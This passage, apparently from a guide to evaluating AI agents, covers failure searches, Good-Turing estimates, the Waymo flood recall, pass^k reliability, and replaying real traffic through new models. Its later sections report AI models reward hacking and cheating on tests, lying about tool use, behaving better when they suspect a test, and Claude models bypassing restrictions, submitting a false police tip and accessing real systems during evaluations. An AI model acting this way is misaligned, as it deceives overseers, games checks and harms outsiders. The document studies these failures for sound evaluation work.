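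Any such count is limited because language models can respond differently to the same input, so one run per combination may not be enough. If the agent fails in a combination 10% of the time, a single run will miss the failure nine times out of ten. The count also covers only the conditions that someone wrote down, so it can show full coverage even when the list is incomplete. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo robotaxi was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A pairwise test set would include that situation only if somebody had listed "officer hidden from view" as a condition.

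### Searching for failures

Evaluators can find some of the missing conditions by trying to make the system fail. In a *stress test*, they make one condition more extreme until the system fails. They might lengthen a conversation from 10 messages to 200, or slow the booking system until the agent starts repeating its commands. In an *adversarial test*, a person or program looks for inputs that cause a specified failure, such as a wrongful deletion. A program can score each attempt by how close it came to causing that failure, then vary the highest-scoring attempts and try again. In an afternoon, this kind of search can find a failure that would take millions of ordinary sessions to appear.

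Adversarial tests alone can't measure how often a system will fail in use. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts designed to trick an airline's AI agent into paying false refunds, and 200 succeed. That 20% success rate depends on how skilled the testers were and when they stopped looking. To estimate the failure rate in use, the airline would also need to know how often real customers send such prompts. The agent will pay about two false refunds per million sessions if one session in 100,000 contains an equally effective attack, and about 200 if one in 1,000 does.

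A failure found through adversarial testing proves that the failure mode exists, and sometimes that is enough reason to act. If a single short message can make the agent delete any account, the airline should fix the flaw without waiting to estimate how often it would occur. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a better search might have found a failure.

Real conversations are another source of failures that nobody had listed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some problems inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Sheahan's team at OpenAI had reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.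 In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. Without providing for a backup or asking what the user meant, ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost everything in the sheet. The mistake became obvious only when the user complained. An operator can learn from such complaints only after the harm has happened, but replaying old conversations through a new model can reveal some new failures before release.

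### Estimating what is still missing

However long the list becomes, evaluators need some idea of how much it leaves out. A formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking offers one. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the failure modes that appeared exactly once in a test:

chance that the next session shows a new failure mode ≈ failure modes seen once / number of sessions

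Suppose the airline runs its agent on 10,000 sessions and sorts the failures by mode. Some modes appear dozens of times, and 12 appear once. The estimated share of sessions with a failure mode that never appeared in the test is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At one million sessions a day, that would be about 1,200 sessions a day.

Evaluators can use the failures they saw to estimate how often new ones will appear. If the 10,000 test sessions are shuffled, the last one shows a failure mode absent from all the others only if it is one of the 12 sessions with a failure mode seen just once. The chance of that is 12 in 10,000. The next real session is in almost the same position as that last test session, so its chance of showing a new failure mode is about the same.

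The algebra is short. If a failure mode occurs in a session with probability p, the chance that a particular session shows it while the other n − 1 do not is p(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all failure modes gives the chance that the last of n sessions shows something new. It also equals the expected number of failure modes seen once, divided by n. Evaluators therefore don't need to know how many failure modes exist or how rare each one is. (If one session can show several new failure modes, the formula gives their average number per session, which is slightly higher than the chance of seeing any.)

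Above all, the estimate assumes that test sessions resemble real ones, and ideally they are a random sample of real use. If 5% of customers pay in foreign currencies and the test includes none of them, the 12 one-off failures give no information about how the agent handles that 5%. Scenarios written by the airline's staff aren't a random sample, and neither are adversarial prompts, which the airline should exclude from the calculation. The airline should also recalculate after changing the agent.

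Sessions must also be independent. If a brief outage causes the same rare failure in 30 test sessions, the failure mode looks common and is left out of the count, even though another sample of 10,000 sessions might have missed it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by sampling across many days and customers.

The estimate also depends on how graders divide failures into modes. If they treat "wrong refund in euros" and "wrong refund in dollars" as separate modes, they will probably count more one-off failures than if they combine the two. They should decide on the categories before counting. The calculation leaves out failures they overlook, so the estimate covers only new failures of a kind they could recognise.

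Even when these assumptions hold, 12 is a small count, and the true figure could easily be 600 or 2,000 sessions a day. The estimate also doesn't show how many failure modes remain. The missing 0.12% could consist of 12 failure modes that each occur once in 10,000 sessions. Another 10,000 test sessions would then reveal seven or eight of them and cut the missing share to about 0.04%. Or it could consist of 1,200 failure modes that each occur once in a million sessions, in which case the same amount of testing would reveal about 12 and leave the missing share almost unchanged. If the estimate barely falls as testing continues, the airline is probably closer to the second situation and will need to rely more on safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as making deletions reversible.

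The formula also leaves out severity. The new failures might all be clumsy phrases, or one might delete the wrong account. The airline's target for wrongful deletions was one in ten million sessions, and 0.12% is 12,000 times as high, so the estimate cannot show that the unseen failures meet that target. Evaluators can repeat the calculation for serious failures alone, but they will usually have very few to count. If no serious failure mode appeared exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is no more reassuring than a perfect score on a small test. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that before a release, Waymo considers a related quantity, the rate at which it discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury.

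### The flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge coverage from outside. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, but recovering the car took days, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026).

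Waymo restricted its service the same day, changing its weather rules and maps to keep cars away from times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. On 24 April its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect because they all used the affected software. The company owns the whole fleet, so it had already applied the interim limits to every car on 20 April. NHTSA noted in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo was still developing a permanent fix, and required an amended report describing it.

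Waymo had apparently considered floods before the recall. According to the recall report, the car recognised the water and slowed down. Waymo also wrote that it was excluding "additional" conditions, which suggests that it had already excluded some. The gap was in how the car responded to the combination of a flooded lane and a higher-speed road. An FMEA of the flood detector could have found nothing wrong, because the detector worked. In STPA terms, the driving software failed to give a command that safety required, which was to stop before the water.

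The public documents do not establish why this gap remained until April. Waymo may never have tested that combination, or it may have tested it and counted slowing down for water as a pass. Or it may have known about the problem and judged it rare enough to accept. The remedy would be a longer list in the first case, a better definition of failure in the second and a stricter target in the third.

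One accident doesn't give a failure rate. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, a spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, so a single accident on a flooded road looks very rare per trip. The rate per flooded, higher-speed road encountered is more useful, but Waymo has not published how many of these roads its cars encountered. Waymo had launched in San Antonio only in late February, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). A Good-Turing estimate based on driving in drier cities would have been a poor guide to the chance of new kinds of failure there in spring.

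The interim limits also had a gap, because restrictions that depend on forecasts and alerts offer little protection when flooding comes first. On 20 May a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta and trapped another empty Waymo car. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo did not answer when asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main.

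One of the newspaper's journalists was in a Waymo that got stuck three times that day. It pulled over into a flooded church car park, later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and finally chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. If the journalist's account is right, the second incident differed from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed down, and suggests that this car did not detect the water or did not judge it dangerous. An evaluator who recorded both as "drives into flood" could fix one failure mode and believe both were gone. Human drivers did not cope perfectly either, since the Atlanta storm submerged several ordinary cars.

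Waymo paused service in six southern cities that month. It resumed in San Antonio in September, after changing its weather alerts and updating the software to detect floodwater better, and opened the service to everyone there in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). It suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Waymo had tracked that storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Seven months after the San Antonio accident, Waymo was still relying partly on keeping its cars away from floods.

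## Testing repeated runs and altered conditions

Evaluators repeat each task, then alter the conditions around it. If the airline runs its agent through each scenario on its list only once, it can easily miss a failure that happens only sometimes. Even five runs have a 59% chance of missing a failure that occurs a tenth of the time. The result may also change if a customer words the request differently or the booking system is slow.

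### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two diverge quickly, as these figures for eight attempts show:

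| Success per attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 98% | over 99.99% | 85% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.2% |

An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has about a 15% chance of failing at least once in eight attempts. To have a 95% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed 99.4% of the time.

pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, such as a programmer who asks for eight versions of a function and runs tests on each. The airline's agent gets one attempt per customer, and a refund paid to the wrong person stays wrong even if the next attempt would have gone well. For this agent, pass^k is the more useful measure.

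### Why the failures are often not independent

The 85% figure assumes that every task is equally likely to fail. In practice, some tasks fail nearly every time and others almost never. Here are three ways an agent could average 98% over 100 tasks:

| Pattern | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 98% of the time | 98% | 85% |
| 90 tasks always succeed, 10 succeed 80% of the time | 98% | 92% |
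| 98 tasks always succeed, 2 always fail | 98% | 98% |

Evaluators get these results by calculating p^8 for each task and then averaging across tasks. If the average success rate is 98%, pass^8 must be between 85% and 98%, depending on how concentrated the failures are.

If two kinds of request always fail, the airline can fix how the system handles them or send them to staff, and the rest of the service is dependable. If every request has a 2% chance of failing, there is no particular kind to block, so the airline needs to check each result or be able to reverse mistakes. Retrying helps only in the second case, and only if something detects that the first attempt failed.

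An AI system may also fail a task every time because the answer key is wrong. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each task. With exactly eight runs, the estimate is the share of tasks that succeeded every time. With more, evaluators can take all possible groups of eight runs and count the share that contain no failure. If a task succeeds in nine runs out of ten, nine of the 45 possible groups have no failures, which gives an estimate of 20%. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method overestimates pass^8 on average because chance variation in the measured success rate inflates the result. Either estimate is very rough for a single task, so evaluators should average over many tasks.

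Each run also has to start from the same state. If the first run cancels a booking, the second has no booking to cancel unless the evaluator restores the database first.

### Changing the conditions

Repeating an identical request measures only the variation the system itself produces. Evaluators test how the system handles outside variation by changing one condition at a time while keeping the correct outcome the same.

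Evaluators can reword the request, for instance with typos, abbreviations or reordered details. Someone has to check that the new wording still asks for the same thing, because a paraphrase that drops "one-way" can make a correct agent look unreliable. Evaluators can also change the data format, so that a departure time arrives as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" or a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber".

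Evaluators can also break a tool by making it time out, return an error or send back an incomplete answer. They then have to decide what counts as success. If the refund tool stays down, the airline's agent should tell the customer and pass the case to staff. An agent that reports the refund as paid has failed more seriously than one that gives up.

Evaluators should record the worst result as well as the mean. Suppose the agent handles four wordings of a refund request correctly every time and a fifth only 60% of the time. The mean is 92%, but the agent will fail four in ten requests that use the fifth wording. The customers who write that way may have something in common, such as a first language other than English.

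The worst result can also be misleading because it partly reflects bad luck. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time with every wording, and evaluators test 20 wordings ten times each, there is an 83% chance that at least one wording will score 80% or lower. Evaluators should rerun the worst condition before concluding that the agent has a particular weakness there.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser's team, at Princeton University, ran tests of all these kinds on its 15 models. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The researchers divide reliability into four dimensions:

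| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree | Five runs per task, comparing outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Whether success survives altered conditions | Accuracy with rewording, tool faults or new data formats, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent can tell when it has failed | The agent's own confidence rating after each task |
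| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | A language model's review of each run |

Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning.

The paper scores each task's outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. With five runs, one result that differs from the other four lowers the score to 0.36. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the paper, reports average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Even at 0.87, roughly one task in six had mixed results across five runs. At the median score of 0.70, between a third and a half did.

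This variation appeared even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. Even at zero, small rounding differences and changes in server load can still alter a model's output. An operator that uses a higher temperature in production should test at that setting and may well find more variation.

An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency because it reliably failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents also tended to choose similar actions in each run but perform them in a different order. The airline's agent could therefore pay a refund before deleting the account the refund depends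 on in one run, but delete the account first in another.

In the robustness tests, eight of the 15 agents had no measurable loss of accuracy when tools failed, and the worst kept 81% of its usual accuracy. Rewording the tasks reduced every agent's accuracy, to between 76% and 96% of its usual level. The researchers conclude that models cope well with genuine technical failures but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in how a task is worded.

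That contrast may owe something to how they designed the tests. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but in the pseudocode they published, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about 2% of calls return an error, so a task with ten calls has a 19% chance of including at least one. The rewording test, however, altered every task, so a fairer comparison would need a much higher rate of visible faults.

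The pseudocode also leaves out the kind of fault that causes double refunds. When a call fails permanently, the testing software never carries out the action, so the agent can safely try again. But a real refund tool may have already paid before it times out. The airline would have to write a test for this fault itself, then check the final balance as well as the agent's reply.

Predictability matters to an operator that wants to send doubtful cases to staff. Recent models have become better *calibrated*, meaning that tasks they rate at 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks could be calibrated by rating every task at 80%, which would be useless for picking out the failures. The researchers therefore also measured, in pairs of one success and one failure, how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%.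 The 15 agents scored between 54% and 75%, and the most accurate of them, which solved 80% of tasks, scored only 54%. An airline using this agent's confidence to choose cases for review would do little better than choosing at random.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation in the airline tasks, even among the newest models. The final version of the study added several 2026 models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The researchers tested each benchmark with only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools), and a different scaffold could give different results. The study also predates models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

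### Consistency on easy questions

Agents may be inconsistent simply because their tasks are long and difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers, without tools or long conversations, on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

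Researchers at Google wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants. Each family started with a seed question that had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to answer the seed question incorrectly at least once in four attempts.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they could succeed at least once on every family. When the researchers required success across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

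The errors must have been scattered over many families that the models could usually solve. If the roughly 3% of wrong answers had all come from families that a model always failed, about 97% of families would have met the stricter standard, but only about 86% did. An operator therefore could not avoid the errors by blocking a few kinds of question. Visual perception is a partial exception, since it accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text.

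Because the researchers kept only seeds that some model had already failed, the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It also gives a miscounted mug the same weight as any other error. But it is good evidence that a model can score 97% on simple questions without answering each one reliably.

### Cheating rates across scenarios

A repeated test is only as reliable as the check that decides whether a run succeeded. An agent that finds a way around the check can pass every time and look perfectly consistent. The Princeton researchers found that GAIA's answers were in a folder their agents could open, and that in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. They removed the answers from the folder and blocked common sites that held copies.

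*Reward hacking* means meeting the measured goal without doing the task. For example, if the airline scores its agent on closed cases, the agent might mark a complaint as resolved without contacting the customer. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

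A spread this wide is useful for choosing a model. An operator considering Gemini 3.8 Flash for unsupervised work has good reason to investigate further. But operators can't tell from these rates how often any of the models would cheat in their own service.

One reason, as with adversarial prompts, is that nobody knows how often agents will have the opportunity to cheat in real use. Gray Swan argues that they have such opportunities many times a day, so the rate of cheating should be very close to zero. An agent that had ten opportunities a day and cheated on 0.8% of them would cheat two or three times a month. If it had ten a year, it would cheat about once in 12 years.

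The average can also mask a high rate in the scenario that matters most to the operator. A rate of 0.8% over 25 equally weighted scenarios could mean 0.8% in each, or 20% in one and zero in the rest. If the scenario with the 20% rate resembled closing complaints, the airline might be better off with a model that cheated 4.1% of the time in every scenario.

Different scenarios can produce quite different results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI models took the first four places, ahead of Opus 5.5. The two organisations may have tested different OpenAI models, but their choice of scenarios could also explain much of the difference.

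An operator's instructions could also raise or lower the rate of cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work can sometimes control this. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test with four scenarios, found that reward hacking-like behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Finally, a measured rate includes only detected cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to search records of past agent tests for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported. It still warned that the tool could have missed some cases, and that its figures were not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". To estimate how often a system cheats in use, an operator needs a sample of its own traffic and a grader that can recognise cheating in it.

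## Replaying real traffic through a new model

An operator that already runs an AI system can use its past conversations as realistic test inputs. In June 2026 OpenAI announced *deployment simulation*, a method that Williams and colleagues developed for doing this. Evaluators replay old conversations through a new model before its release and count how often the new replies go wrong. Because the inputs come from ordinary users, evaluators can also use the count to forecast the failure rate after release.

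### How a replay works

If the airline wanted to move its support agent to a newer model, it would go through five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and remove everything after it, including the old agent's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
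4. Add any discoveries to the list, fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count. If 30 replies in 100,000 promise a refund that the fare rules forbid, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The comparison after release can show that the safety test's predictions were wrong. The airline would learn whether the audit missed an important kind of failure, whether it correctly forecast which known kinds would become more common and which less, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. It would not learn about failures its graders overlook, since both counts would omit them.

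Each replay covers a single reply, because the customer's next recorded message answered the old model and may make no sense after the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model, so a replay can't fully show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start.

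### Testing the forecasts on ChatGPT

The researchers tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, with a GPT-5 model as the grader. Eleven categories concern harmful content, such as hate or graphic violence, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

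All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. So an airline that built its agent through the API would learn little about its own failure rates from these results and would have to replay its own conversations.

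The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these in its launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the harmful-content categories. The other forecast assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous release.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the real rate of a harmful-content category covered by the challenging prompts changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures with any model and so gave no direction. The results are closer when small changes are included, with the simulation right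 in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The forecasts of exact rates are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold or more. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous release in the study.

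### The claim that failed

The researchers had *preregistered* their main claim, meaning that they recorded it and the scoring rule before looking at the outcomes. They expected the simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than GPT-5.2's rates would. They scored each forecast rate f against the number of failures K among N real replies:

loss = −[K ln f + (N − K) ln(1 − f)] / N

A forecast has a high loss if it made the observed number of failures seem improbable. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the results did not support the claim (p = 0.66). Five categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

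| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The simulation failed badly on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It forecast that this behaviour would almost disappear, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A release team that relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Even without this category, the simulation's average loss would have been slightly higher than that from using the old rates as the forecast.

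The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Evaluators can't use this to choose between the two forecasts, because they don't know beforehand how much each category will change. With errors this large, it seems sensible to investigate any forecast of a sharp increase but not to relax a safeguard because of a forecast decrease.

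The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but these forecasts were not statistically significantly better than either alternative. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The final advantage over challenging prompts was just significant (p = 0.047), but they do not count it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

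The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have detected it before release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour with GPT-5.4, and concluded that none occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for this.

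### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from production or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it through its own conversations. The inputs were now right, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. The total error is the product of two factors:

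forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate in own-traffic replay) × (rate in own-traffic replay / actual rate)

The first factor is the error from the inputs, and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can cancel out: if the old conversations double the measured rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is correct only by coincidence.

Differences between the replay environment and production caused the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the differences must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software than ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this, but the published forecasts don't show how much the fix helps.

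The airline could run a similar check before release by replaying its current agent through that agent's past conversations. If the replay produces five wrong refunds per 100,000 sessions and the real records contain 20, the simulation is missing three-quarters of them. The airline should then distrust a low forecast for the new agent too.

Errors from the inputs are harder to remove because nobody has next month's conversations. Using the most recent conversations probably helps. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one release to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this.

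### Whether the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises that it is being tested. Upstox, a financial news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more closely with safety expectations when it suspected a test, an effect Anthropic called moderate. If a model misbehaved in 1% of real conversations but in only 0.2% of those it took for tests, a recognisable test would understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five.

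The OpenAI researchers compared real conversations, replayed ones and ones from traditional tests, all with replies by GPT-5.2. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation came from a test. A monitor also searched the model's reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone might check or score its work.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
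|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

Traditional tests were easy to spot largely because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". A model that can recognise a test when asked may still give little thought to being tested while it works. The judges recognised 99.9% of the problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, as tests, but GPT-5.2's reasoning contained metagaming in only 1.5% of them. Metagaming was much more common in tests designed to tempt a model into scheming or cheating, appearing in 62% to 76% of cases.

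These figures strongly support using real conversations, and OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests already do. But the averages could be similar even if the results differ in the small share of conversations where serious misbehaviour is likely. The comparison also covers ordinary chat, where the evaluator only has to reproduce text.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions depend on the state of other systems. By the time the airline replays an old refund request, it has already paid the refund and the flight has left. If it connected the new agent to the live refund tool, the agent might pay the customer again. Williams and colleagues write that it can be impractical to reconstruct the old state of every system, but that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the evaluators want to forecast.

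Their solution is to have a second language model stand in for the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It has four aids:

- a record of the original session
- a copy of the relevant code from that time, in which it can run commands that need no outside access
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

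The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replaced it in the replay. The researchers then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. With all four aids, the judge's error rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still detect a difference. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 through its own sessions, the misbehaviour rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

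The record of the original session helps least when the new agent acts differently from the old one, which is also when new failures are likely. If the old agent asked a customer what "close it" meant and the new one deletes the account, the record contains no response to a deletion command. The simulation also has to include tool failures, because the researchers observe that unexpected ones often lead to misbehaviour. A simulated refund tool that always works could make the agent look safer than it is.

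### When tests reach real websites

Some developers have instead let models act on the live internet during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which this went wrong. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on access to data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

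On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. Claude used the page's form to send a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude had been told not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

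In another case, an unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A practice copy is a weak safeguard if the agent can still reach the original.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour *persistence*, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The tests revealed a failure mode that customers' agents might share, but they involved outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, while the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A simulated website would probably have revealed the same behaviour without sending anything to the police.

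Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such actions. It has therefore dropped some public tests and moved others offline. This affects comparisons between models because, as Search Engine Journal reports, public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default. Evaluators also have to check that tests meant to be isolated actually are. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from or through an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

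### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their anonymised chats published. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but an operator using these forecasts to choose between two models would still often pick the wrong one.

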